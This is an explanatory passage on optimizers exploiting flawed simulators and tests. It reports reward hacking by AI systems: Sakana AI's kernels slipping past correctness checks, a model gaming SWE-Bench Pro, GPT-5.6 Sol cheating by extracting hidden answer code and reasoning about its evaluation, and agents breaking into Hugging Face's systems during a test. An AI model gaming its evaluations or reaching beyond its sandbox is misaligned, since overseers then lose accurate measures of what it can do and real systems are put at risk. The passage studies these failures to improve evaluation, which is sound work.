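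A policy that scores well in one simulator can score poorly in another. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?*, trained policies to balance a pole in the physics engines PyBullet and MuJoCo, 100 for each combination of engine and learning method. Using the TD3 method, policies trained in PyBullet averaged 182 points out of 200 in PyBullet and 2.4 in MuJoCo. Those trained in MuJoCo averaged 199 in MuJoCo and 112 in PyBullet.

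It is unclear how much of this was exploitation. Policies trained in MuJoCo with another method, DDPG, averaged 17 points in MuJoCo but 105 in PyBullet, so the PyBullet version was probably easier. If so, a policy could do well in PyBullet and fail in MuJoCo without exploiting any error in PyBullet's physics.

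## Policies trained inside learned simulators

The video models that score robot policies are learned simulators, which are neural networks trained on recordings to predict what happens next. Researchers also train policies inside such networks, where an optimizer can find policies that exploit the network's errors. These errors are hard to fix because they come from millions of numbers set by training, whereas Sims could patch a faulty collision check in code he had written.

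### How errors grow over a rollout

To build a learned simulator, researchers record an agent acting in the target environment. Each step gives a state sₜ, an action aₜ and the next state sₜ₊₁. They then train a network f to minimize the average squared difference between f(sₜ, aₜ) and sₜ₊₁.

To run the network as a simulator, a program starts from a recorded state, gets an action from the policy, predicts the next state and feeds that prediction back into the network:

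ŝₜ₊₁ = f(ŝₜ, aₜ)

After the first step, the network works only from its own predictions. Suppose every prediction adds a new error of size ε and multiplies the error already present by L. After n steps the total error is

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

The table gives this total as a multiple of ε.

| L | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 8.0 | 19.9 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
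| 1.05 | 1 | 12.6 | 2,610 |

All three networks look equally accurate one step ahead, but after 100 steps the third is useless. This growth in prediction error is called compounding error. It depends on how errors in a network's earlier predictions affect its later ones, which single-step tests don't measure.

### Why policies leave the data

A learned simulator is usually accurate only near its training data. It still returns predictions for unfamiliar states and actions, but these may be too pessimistic or too optimistic, and optimization steers the policy towards the ones that are too optimistic.

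Suppose a familiar gait earns 7 points, and the network predicts this correctly. A hundred unfamiliar movements earn 3 points each, but the network's predictions for them are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 3. The highest of those hundred predictions will be about 10.5 on average, so the optimizer will usually choose a movement worth 3 points over one worth 7. Checking the network on new recordings of the familiar gait would not reveal these errors.

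### Monsters that stopped firing

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an early case from a version of the video game Doom. The agent moves left or right to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average score above 750 counts as solving the task.

The researchers recorded 10,000 games in which the agent moved at random. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers. A second network, with a memory, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. An evolutionary algorithm then searched for a small policy with 1,088 adjustable numbers that survived as long as possible in the predicted game. In a later version of the paper, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) add that they never tried training a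 policy in the real game.

In early experiments, the agent learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from firing during some rollouts. It could also move so that fireballs disappeared as they began to form. Neither trick works in the real game. The policy also received the contents of the second network's memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory. This access made it easier to find movements that manipulated the network's predictions.

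They addressed this by making the predicted game more random. The second network gave probabilities for several possible outcomes, and a setting called the temperature, τ, controlled how the program drew from them. In the usual method, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if a monster has a 10% chance of firing, a temperature of 0.1 reduces that chance to about 3 in 10 billion, and a temperature of 1.15 raises it to about 13%. Higher temperatures also add more random variation to each outcome.

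The table shows the average survival time and its spread for policies trained at five temperatures.

| Temperature | Score in the learned simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

An agent that moved at random survived for 210 steps in the real game, and the best previous result was 820. At a temperature of 0.1, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. With the main danger missing, almost any policy would have scored well in the simulator, so exploiting the flaw took no clever search, and dodging gave no advantage during evolution.

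Like the variation between trials in Jakobi's simulators, the randomness made exploits less reliable. But it didn't correct the network, which could not keep track of the number of monsters. The researchers also needed the real game to find the best temperature. Scores in the learned simulator fell steadily as the temperature rose, so anyone who relied on them would have chosen 0.1, the setting that scored worst in the real game.

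Random play was enough to cover this simple game. For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed a loop in which the current policy acts in the real environment, and the new recordings improve the simulator before the policy trains again.

### A learned simulator for a walking robot

*Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) used such a loop for ANYmal D, a version of the four-legged robot ANYmal. Earlier ANYmal policies came from a physics engine with a learned motor model, but here a network replaced the whole engine. Fifty times per simulated second, it predicted 45 numbers, including the body's velocity and tilt and the angle, speed and torque of each joint.

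The network took the last 32 steps as input and, during training, predicted the next eight from its own earlier predictions, which penalized errors that grew from one prediction to the next. The usual alternative, *teacher forcing*, supplies the true previous state at every step, so the network never trains on inputs that contain its own errors. Policies then trained in simulated rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds.

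Early in training, the policy also exploited small optimistic errors, which made the predicted rewards higher than the true ones. The gap narrowed as the program kept recording the current policy's behaviour and updating the network.

The policies worked on ANYmal D and on a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, without further training, and stayed upright after unexpected knocks. Two other methods of training with a learned simulator produced no policies that could run on the robots. Li and colleagues report a "real tracking reward" of 0.90 both for their method and for a policy trained directly in a physics engine, but they write that the best policies from accurate physics engines still perform better. Their network had learned from six million steps of physics simulation, so this result doesn't show that a learned simulator removes the need for a conventional one.

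Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, recorded about an hour of a real ANYmal D walking, or 180,000 time steps, and trained a policy from this data without a physics engine. The policy walked on the real robot. They attribute much of this success to the quality of the data, which came from an expert policy that never fell. The method therefore needed a policy that could already walk. The learned simulator only had to be accurate for good walking, and a penalty discouraged the new policy from doing anything else.

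### An audit of the simulator

Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, tested the Robotic World Model independently, mostly on a 2017 laptop. He started from what Li and colleagues had released: the code, one trained network and a 200-second recording of simulated walking. Before training anything, he rebuilt the network and checked that its outputs exactly matched those of the original code.

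The audit supports the main claim about training. One step ahead, teacher-forced networks had 10% less error than networks trained on their own predictions, but they had twice as much after 100 steps and five times as much after 368. Singh also measured how a tiny difference between two runs of the same network changed over time. It grew exponentially at a rate of 0.61 per second in networks trained one step ahead and shrank at 0.43 per second in those trained eight steps ahead. At these rates, a small error grows to about 3.4 times its size over a two-second rollout in the one-step networks and shrinks to about 0.4 times its size in the eight-step networks.

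Even the better networks were not very accurate. Over two seconds, in which the robot travelled 1.5 m, their predictions of its position were off by 0.51 m. Assuming that the robot kept its last measured velocity gave a smaller error, 0.45 m.

### Simulators that had never recorded a fall

Singh then trained policies inside the networks and tested them in a physics model of ANYmal D he had built in MuJoCo. To check this model, he ran the walking policy released by Li and colleagues in it, and the simulated robot fell in only 1 of 80 episodes.

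A policy trained in the released network fell in 10% of its episodes. Policies trained in three of Singh's rebuilt networks fell in all 80 episodes, even though they had earned more reward during training (3.79 to 5.13, compared with 2.07 for the first policy). Selecting a policy by simulated reward would therefore have ruled out the only one that usually stayed upright.

Much of this happened because none of the recording's 10,000 rows contains a fall, so the rebuilt networks had no examples of falling to learn from. When the failing policies ran inside these networks, at most one of 512 simulated episodes ended in a fall. The policies could therefore move in ways that would topple a robot without losing any reward. Their simulated movements were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the released walking policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy trained in the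 released network.

This is strong evidence of exploitation, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two sets of networks. The rebuilt networks learned from about 0.13% as much data as Li and colleagues reported using, and these three had no penalty for unfamiliar behaviour. When Singh added the penalty to another rebuilt network, one policy stood still and another fell in every episode.

Singh also generated six million steps in his physics model, a quarter of them from earlier policies, most of which walked badly or not at all. A network trained on this data for long enough predicted the physics better than the released network at 1, 8 and 100 steps. Yet the released walking policy fell in 39% of simulated episodes inside this network and in none inside the released one. Singh later found two mistakes in how he had trained these networks, so their failure doesn't show that more data is useless.

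### Better predictions and worse walking

In a more controlled experiment, Singh made small changes to the released network, which already produced walking policies. He continued its training on data from his physics model, saved copies along the way, and trained two or three new policies in each of 18 copies.

He scored each step of a policy's test in the physics model by

exp(−[‖v − c‖² + (ω − c_ω)²]/0.25)

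where v and ω are the robot's velocity and turning rate, and c and c_ω are the commanded ones. Every step after a fall scored zero. The released walking policy averaged 0.942 and a robot that stood still 0.069. A copy failed if at least two of its policies scored below 0.15.

| Learning rate | Extra training steps | Copies tested | Copies that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Original | 20 | 4 | 4 |
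| Original | 80 | 4 | 4 |
| One tenth | 80 | 2 | 0 |
| One tenth | 160 | 2 | 2 |
| One tenth | 320 | 2 | 2 |

All 18 copies predicted the physics more accurately than the released network at one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed. The three copies with the lowest error at either distance were all among those 13. Only two copies were more accurate than the released network at 100 steps, so part of the damage was visible in longer predictions, but 100-step error did not clearly rank the networks by how well their policies performed either.

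Running a trusted policy inside each network was a better way to rank the networks than eight-step error. Singh ran the released walking policy in all 19 networks, the original and its copies, and measured how well it followed commands and how much each network's five built-in predictors disagreed while it walked. Rankings by these two measures had correlations of 0.84 and 0.79, respectively, with the ranking by walking score. The correlation for eight-step error was about −0.4.

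This test differs from checking predictions against a recording, because the policy reacts to the simulated states and can lose its balance in them. But it requires a policy that already works, which a team building its first simulator may not have. All 19 networks also came from the same original, so Singh warns that the test may only measure how far each copy has moved from the network in which the trusted policy was trained.

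The rest of the audit has limits too. Singh worked alone, tested nothing on a real robot, and built the physics model he used to judge which policies could walk. His policies trained for 500 updates, compared with 2,500 in *Offline Robotic World Model*, and even those from the released network fell in about a third of episodes in the main tests. He set his rules for judging the results before running the experiments. Under those rules, his main tests of which check best predicts walking were inconclusive, and the success of the trusted-policy test was a secondary result.

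Li and colleagues showed that a learned simulator can produce policies that work on real robots. The failures in Singh's audit came from networks he had rebuilt or altered, so they don't cast doubt on those hardware results. But they show that low prediction error on recordings is a poor reason to expect the same success from another network.

### What the remedies assume

The simplest way to limit compounding error is to start many short rollouts from recorded states instead of running a few long ones. In the example with L = 1.05, stopping after 10 steps reduces the final error from 2,610 to 12.6 times the one-step error. This approach assumes that the recordings contain the states from which the policy needs to practise. Short rollouts also miss slow consequences. At 50 steps per second, a ten-step rollout lasts 0.2 seconds, so a stumble that ends in a fall one second later would go unpenalised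 unless another part of the learning method estimated that later loss. Li and colleagues partly blame short rollouts for one competing method's trouble with walking.

Another remedy penalizes the policy where the simulator is uncertain. *Offline Robotic World Model* trains a group of five predictors, called an ensemble, and treats their disagreement u as a measure of uncertainty. The policy receives

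r̃ = r − λu

instead of the ordinary reward r, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If five predictors give forward speeds of 0.49 to 0.51 m/s, the policy loses almost nothing. If they range from 0.2 to 0.9 m/s, it loses much more.

Li and colleagues found that with λ at 0.5 or less, policies earned high simulated rewards but collided or could not walk when tested outside the learned simulator. At 2 or more, the robot mostly stood still. A value of 1 worked well, but they warn that other tasks may need a different one. Finding the right value requires tests outside the learned simulator, as choosing the temperature did for Doom.

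The penalty relies on the predictors disagreeing where they are wrong. In the released network, larger disagreement tended to go with larger error, and Singh found a correlation of 0.90 between the two after 100 steps. But the disagreement was far too small. To cover the usual 68% of outcomes, he would have had to multiply it by 6.6 after one step and by 31 after 100. A larger λ could make up for a constant factor, but no single λ fits both the start and the end of a rollout.

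Predictors can also share an error. The five in the released network shared 89% of their parameters and learned from the same data. If that data contains no falls, all five may predict that the robot stays up, and the penalty is then close to zero where it is most needed. Domain randomization has the same weakness when every version of a simulator contains the same bug.

Too much disagreement causes a different failure. If each step of walking earns 1 point and the penalty is 1.5, every step loses half a point, and the best policy is to end the episode as soon as possible. This happened in one of Singh's networks, where simulated episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1 during training. He suggests the same effect may explain why his more accurate copies produced worse walkers, since disagreement rose in most of them, but he has not tested this.

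### Training the simulator against the policy

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* proposes changing what the simulator learns. Ordinary training reduces the average prediction error, even for details that don't affect the task. If a television in the background shows static, for example, a network may spend much of its capacity on predicting the static. The paper instead looks for the simulator with the smallest worst-case reality gap:

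min over M̂ of max over π of |V(π; M̂, R) − V(π; M, R)|

In this two-player game, one player looks for a policy whose simulated and real scores differ as much as possible, and the other changes the simulator to reduce that difference.

Searching through all policies would take too much computation, so the practical version replaces the first player with a second network, called a critic. The critic learns to tell real transitions from simulated ones, and the simulator learns to make them harder to tell apart. The proof that this limits the reality gap depends on κ, the largest ratio between how often any relevant policy reaches a situation and how often the data contains it. Suppose a simulator is wrong in 1% of the recorded situations, but a policy spends half its time in them. The ratio is 50, and an average error of 0.01 on the data becomes 0.5 for that policy. If a relevant policy reaches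 a situation that the data never contains, no finite κ exists and the guarantee does not hold.

The paper proposes collecting data where the simulator is wrong. It defines a task in the real environment in which the reward at each step is the simulator's prediction error. Under certain smoothness conditions, the reality gap of every policy is at most a constant times the greatest total error that any policy can accumulate in this task. An ordinary reinforcement learning method can therefore search for situations the simulator predicts badly, and recordings of those situations can improve the simulator.

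In the paper's control-task experiments, the approach reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered most. The approach assumes that a policy can safely look for the simulator's worst errors in the real environment. For a network that has learned only from good walking, those errors probably include falls, so a legged robot would have to fall repeatedly to collect the missing data.

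## Software test environments for evolved programs and language-model agents

Developers also test ordinary software in stand-ins for the environment where it will run. A test suite is a set of sample inputs with checks on the outputs. A sandbox is an isolated part of a computer where a program can run without affecting anything else. A simulated user is a program, now usually a language model, that acts as a customer. None of these needs a physics engine, but an optimizer can score well in any of them without doing the intended task.

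### Programs that passed their tests

GenProg uses evolution to repair faulty programs. A person supplies the program and some tests, and GenProg makes altered copies and favours those that pass the most tests. Lehman and colleagues describe what happened when MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked that the numbers in the output were in order, which for an output y₁, …, yₙ means that

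yᵢ ≤ yᵢ₊₁ for every i from 1 to n − 1

Given a sorting program to repair, GenProg produced one that always returned an empty list. This passed the test because an empty list has no numbers out of order. A better test would also have checked that the output contained the same numbers as the input. The people who wrote the tests had human programmers in mind, and few programmers would repair a sorting program this way.

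In another experiment, researchers scored programs on how closely their output matched the correct answers, which were stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One program had deleted the answer files when it ran, and with no answers left to compare, the test gave every program full marks. Sims's twitching swimmers had exploited an error already in the physics code, but this program changed the test itself, which it could do because it had access to the test's files.

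A third project limited how much processor time a program could use. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used none.

The researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the scoring or forbidding certain behaviours. Similar precautions are still in use. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of the code-evolving system AlphaEvolve, advises them to reject programs that contain commands for accessing the operating system and to check that the code outside the evolving part has not changed. It also recommends testing the winning programs on data not used in the search.

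### Ofria's organisms

Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, evolve to withstand harmful mutations. An organism that performed certain tasks could run its code faster and so copy itself faster, and Ofria tried to keep these speed gains out of the experiment. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and ran the mutant in an isolated test environment. The system deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent.

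Copying rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the main environment. This behavior could evolve without any understanding of the test, because the system deleted fast mutants only if their speed showed up in the test environment.

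Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs, drawn in the same way as those in the main environment. This helped, but the rates kept rising, because the organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. Suppose a mutant performs a task with probability p, and the test catches it only when it does. Its chance of passing is 1 − p. If n such mutants arise, the chance that at least one passes is

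1 − pⁿ

With p = 0.5 and ten mutants, this is 99.9%, and even with p = 0.9 it is 65%. Testing each mutant once could delay the faster organisms but not keep them out.

Tracking copying rates along each line of descent finally worked. In real time, the system removed any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. Organisms no longer gained any advantage by behaving differently in a separate test.

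### Sakana AI's correction

Language models can now propose the changes to a program that GenProg made at random. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolution to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Each kernel had to replace an operation from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and give the same result in less time. The score was

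speedup = time taken by the PyTorch operation / time taken by the kernel

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported speedups of up to 381 times for one operation and 147 times for another. The median speedup over all 250 tasks was 1.34 times.

Outside analysts could not confirm Sakana AI's figures. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025), the company then admitted that some kernels had escaped the correctness check through a weakness in how the evaluation program handled memory. The system could also exploit flaws in the tasks. The company apologized, said it had strengthened the evaluation and promised a revised paper. Before publication, it had thrown out some results because the system had reused answers from an earlier PyTorch run.

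*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a language model to write kernels, describes a memory bug in KernelBench, a standard set of kernel-writing tasks. The evaluation program ran the PyTorch operation first, then gave the new kernel the same memory for its output, with the right answers still in it. A kernel that computed a tenth of the output and left the rest untouched would therefore pass. Running the new kernel first fixed the problem. Sakana AI's exploit may have been a different one.

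Lange, Sun and colleagues published the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, in September 2025. They ran a new version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times, or 1.49 times without the tasks they judged to be compromised. Some kernels had reached fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

They excluded tasks for several reasons. In some, every correct output lay between −0.01 and 0.01, so a kernel could pass by returning only zeros if the checker accepted errors of up to 0.01. In others, the output hardly changed with the input, so a kernel could ignore the input. Many more used an inefficient PyTorch operation as the baseline.

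A kernel can legitimately achieve a large speedup if the operation it replaces is wasteful. Multiplying two n × n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications of single numbers. If one matrix is zero except on its diagonal, a kernel that skips the zeros needs only n². Sakana AI's speedup of about 57 for this operation could therefore have come from a correct kernel. Its speedup of 147 was for lower triangular matrices, which have zeros above the diagonal. When both matrices have this form, skipping those zeros leaves about n³/6 multiplications, a sixfold saving that can't by itself explain the 147. The drop from 3.13 to 1.49 thus reflects both exploits and comparisons with wasteful operations.

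Lange and colleagues also built a stricter evaluation, with varied inputs and several ways of measuring time. Language models checked each kernel for mistakes before it ran and were correct in 73% to 82% of cases, depending on the type of mistake. The best speedups in this evaluation were around 2.5x.

A sudden large gain can be a warning of an exploit, as it was for Feldt with his aircraft brake. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, from the AI company Poolside, describes one of the company's training runs, in which a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, jumped 20% over a weekend to about 64%. That would have put it at the top of the public ranking, above larger models. The team suspected an exploit because the model's scores on other benchmarks had not jumped, and they found one. In robotics, a second simulator can provide the same kind of check.

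### Three time horizons for one model

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, had the same problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

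METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using forbidden strategies. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

How evaluators score cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts 16-hour tasks ten times, solves three properly, cheats in five and fails in two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the evaluators discard the five runs with cheating. The time horizon is below 16 hours if cheating counts as failure and above 16 hours under either alternative.

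| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The highest figure is far outside the range in which the tasks give reliable results. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is about five and a half years of full-time work. The figure of 11.3 hours could be too low, because the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks on which it cheated, or too high, if METR missed some of the cheating.

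METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR writes that the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

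How much an agent cheats depends on the test as well as the model. METR notes that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect it. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that measures how often agents game their tests, found much more gaming on ambiguous programming problems. Some of these problems had tests that accepted only one of several valid answers or contradicted the instructions, so an agent that solved them honestly would probably fail.

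METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so visible, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice more dangerous behaviour too. METR would worry more if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, because training might have taught that model to avoid detection. GPT-5.6 Sol already reasoned about the evaluation environment during the tests. Ofria's organisms are a simple precedent. After his system began deleting fast copiers, they stopped appearing in the test but remained in the population.

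### Exploits that work outside the sandbox

A sandbox contains the same kinds of things as the computers it stands in for, such as files, memory and network connections. A command that deletes files in a sandbox will also delete files when run outside it, if the program has permission. An error in a physics engine, by contrast, can be exploited only inside the simulator, because a real swimmer can't gain energy from a badly computed time step.

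Some software exploits fail in real use, just as bad simulated gaits fail on a real floor. A program that returns an empty list is useless to someone who needs sorted numbers, and a kernel that copies the right answer from memory fails when nothing has computed that answer. Other exploits keep working because the target has the same weakness as the test environment. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 university class in which students' programs played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One evolved player made its first move extremely far away. Its opponents' programs enlarged their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory, crashed and lost the match. The exploit worked on any opponent that stored the board this way.

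This makes a trial in the target environment a weaker check than it is in robotics. A robot that depends on a simulator's error usually performs badly in the real world, but a program or agent whose exploit also works on real computers can score about as well there as it did in the simulator.

NIST, the US standards agency, considers task loopholes an especially serious problem in tests of agents, which can often run code or use the internet. In August 2026, OpenAI and outside investigators reported that OpenAI agents had broken into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. Evaluators therefore have to make a sandbox secure as well as accurate.

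### Simulated users and real customers

A sandbox can contain an exact copy of a company's software but not of its customers, so in τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents, a language model plays the customer. The model receives written instructions, such as to book a certain flight, and talks to the agent, which can read and change a database. A program then checks whether the database ended up in the correct state.

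*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) notes that many studies use simulated users but few compare them directly with people. Two studies from 2026 made this comparison by having people play the customer in τ-bench.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people for 165 airline and retail tasks and ran the same tasks with 31 simulated users. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of cases with people. Its success rate was higher, up to 77.8%, when most of the general-purpose language models played the user. It was lower with four models trained to imitate people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following the instructions.

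The table compares people with one of the simulated users, GPT-4o. The researchers identified these features mostly by matching words, so the figures are approximate.

| Share of the customer's messages that were or contained | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

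Simulated users also tended to give all the necessary details at once and to respond mildly when something went wrong. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for the agent. When they told one simulated user to behave more like the people in the study, some features improved, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The automatic check was a separate source of error. Of the conversations it marked as failures, participants judged 70.6% successful. Of those it marked as successes, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. The participants may be wrong in some of these cases, since a customer can't see everything an agent does in a database.

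Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested GPT-4o as the agent. Changing only the language model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate on retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. To compare simulated users with people, they chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent never completed with a simulated user to tasks it always completed.

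The average over those levels was therefore 50% by design. With participants in the United States it was 45.2%, which looks like good agreement, but the individual levels differed much more. Tasks with a simulated success rate of 0% had a rate of 30.8% with people, and those at 60% had 39.0%. To keep such differences from cancelling out, Seshadri and colleagues used the measure

E = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

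where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with people and simulated users at level i, and wᵢ is that level's share of the conversations with people. The result was 15.1 percentage points.

Chance may explain part of this error, because the researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each. A task with a true success rate of 15% would fail all five runs 44% of the time and be counted among the hardest.

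The agreement also varied with the customers' dialect. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The error E was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second, so a single correction to the simulated scores would not work for both.

Each study tested only one agent with people, so neither can show whether simulated users rank agents correctly, the question Kadian and colleagues asked about navigation robots. Simulated users probably help some agents more than others, which could make the ranking wrong. For example, an agent that never asks for missing details may do well with a simulated customer who supplies them all but badly with a real customer who doesn't. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then repeating a smaller set of easy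 and hard tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds.

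## Why a search finds flaws that the designers' tests miss

Competent people wrote the tests that GenProg's empty lists and Ofria's organisms passed. They checked for the behaviour they expected, and the search produced something else. This keeps happening partly because a search can reach behaviour that ordinary tests almost never cover, and partly because it selects candidates whose scores are too high. A policy's actions also determine which situations the simulator has to compute.

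### Rare behaviour

Designers usually test a simulator on things they expect a robot to do, such as standing, walking and bumping into walls. Random tests cover more behaviour, but still very little of it. If a flaw affects one behaviour in a million, the chance that at least one of 1,000 random tests hits it is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001

or 0.1%. It would take about 693,000 tests to have an even chance.

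An optimizer may need far fewer tests than random testing does, because it can follow rising scores to the flaw. Suppose a flaw appears only when 20 yes-or-no features of a movement all have the right value, so that only one of about a million combinations (2²⁰) triggers it. If each correct feature raises the score a little, a search can change one feature at a time, keep the changes that help, and reach the flaw in at most 21 tests. If only the complete combination raises the score, the search can't tell which changes bring it closer and does no better than random testing.

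Sims's swimmers could learn to exploit the error gradually, since a slightly faster twitch gained slightly more energy from it. Feldt's brake programs had no such gradual path. The search probably found the overflow because many of the programs applied the brakes far too hard, which no engineer would have thought to test.

A tester also has to recognize a flaw when it appears, while an optimizer can exploit one without recognizing it, as long as it raises the score. In *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues tested automatic detectors on 1,000 video clips, mostly of games, half of which showed a physics failure such as a police car hovering above a street. The best detector was right about 69.2% of the clips, compared with about 50% for guessing. Most of the failures came from YouTube, where players post faults they have already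 noticed, so subtler failures would probably be harder to detect.

### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose all the candidates in a search are equally good in reality, and the simulator's scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The candidate with the largest positive error then gets the highest score. On average, that score is 2.5 points too high if the search compares 100 candidates, 3.9 points too high with 10,000, and 4.9 points too high with a million.

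*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimate for every option is right on average, the chosen option tends to turn out worse than its estimate. If A is the option with the highest estimate and B is the one that is really best, then A's estimate is at least as high as B's estimate, and B's estimate is right on average. So A's estimate is on average at least as high as B's true value, which is at least as high as A's true value.

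The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ. The table shows this for three options whose true values are equally spaced, again with errors that have a standard deviation of 1.

| Distance between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The disappointment figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) issued after a reader found errors in some of the original numbers. They traced the errors to their simulation, which had given 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a distance of 1.

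Real simulator errors are rarely independent, because similar policies use the same parts of the program. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the excess in the winning score is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The error that all candidates share shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect which one wins.

Errors can also have a heavier tail than a normal distribution, because one bug can add much more to a score than ordinary inaccuracy does. The table compares the average excess in the winning score under three assumptions. The last column adds a bug that gives 50 extra points to one candidate in 10,000.

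| Candidates | Independent normal errors | Correlation of 0.75 | Independent errors and a rare bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 52 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 10,000 adds only about a point to the excess if the errors are normal, but 30 points with the bug. The bug would be hard to notice beforehand, because it raises the standard deviation of the errors only from 1 to 1.12. A designer who measured the errors of 300 random policies would have a 3% chance of including one that triggered it.

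The figures in the table are for a random sample of candidates, but most searches make altered copies of the best candidates found so far. If similar policies have similar errors, a small gain from a flaw can lead the search to a larger gain. Correlated errors can therefore make flaws easier to exploit, even though they reduce the excess in a random sample.

The usual remedy, described in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. If real scores have a mean of m and a standard deviation of τ, and the errors have a standard deviation of σ, the adjusted score is

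m + [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] × (simulated score − m)

With m = 50, τ = 3 and σ = 4, a simulated score of 70 becomes 57.2. This makes the winner less disappointing on average, but it doesn't change the order of the candidates, so a policy that came first by exploiting a flaw still comes first. The formula also assumes normally distributed errors and does not allow for a rare 50-point bug.

### Fresh seeds from a flawed simulator

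Another remedy is to choose the winner with one set of data and judge it with another. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares several ways of correcting the estimated value of the best-looking option, and finds that cross-fitting, a method of this kind, works best when the options are similar. In a simulator, the easiest way to get new data is to change the random seed, a number that determines random choices such as starting positions and sensor noise.

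This only removes part of the error. If V_train is a policy's average score on the seeds used in training, then

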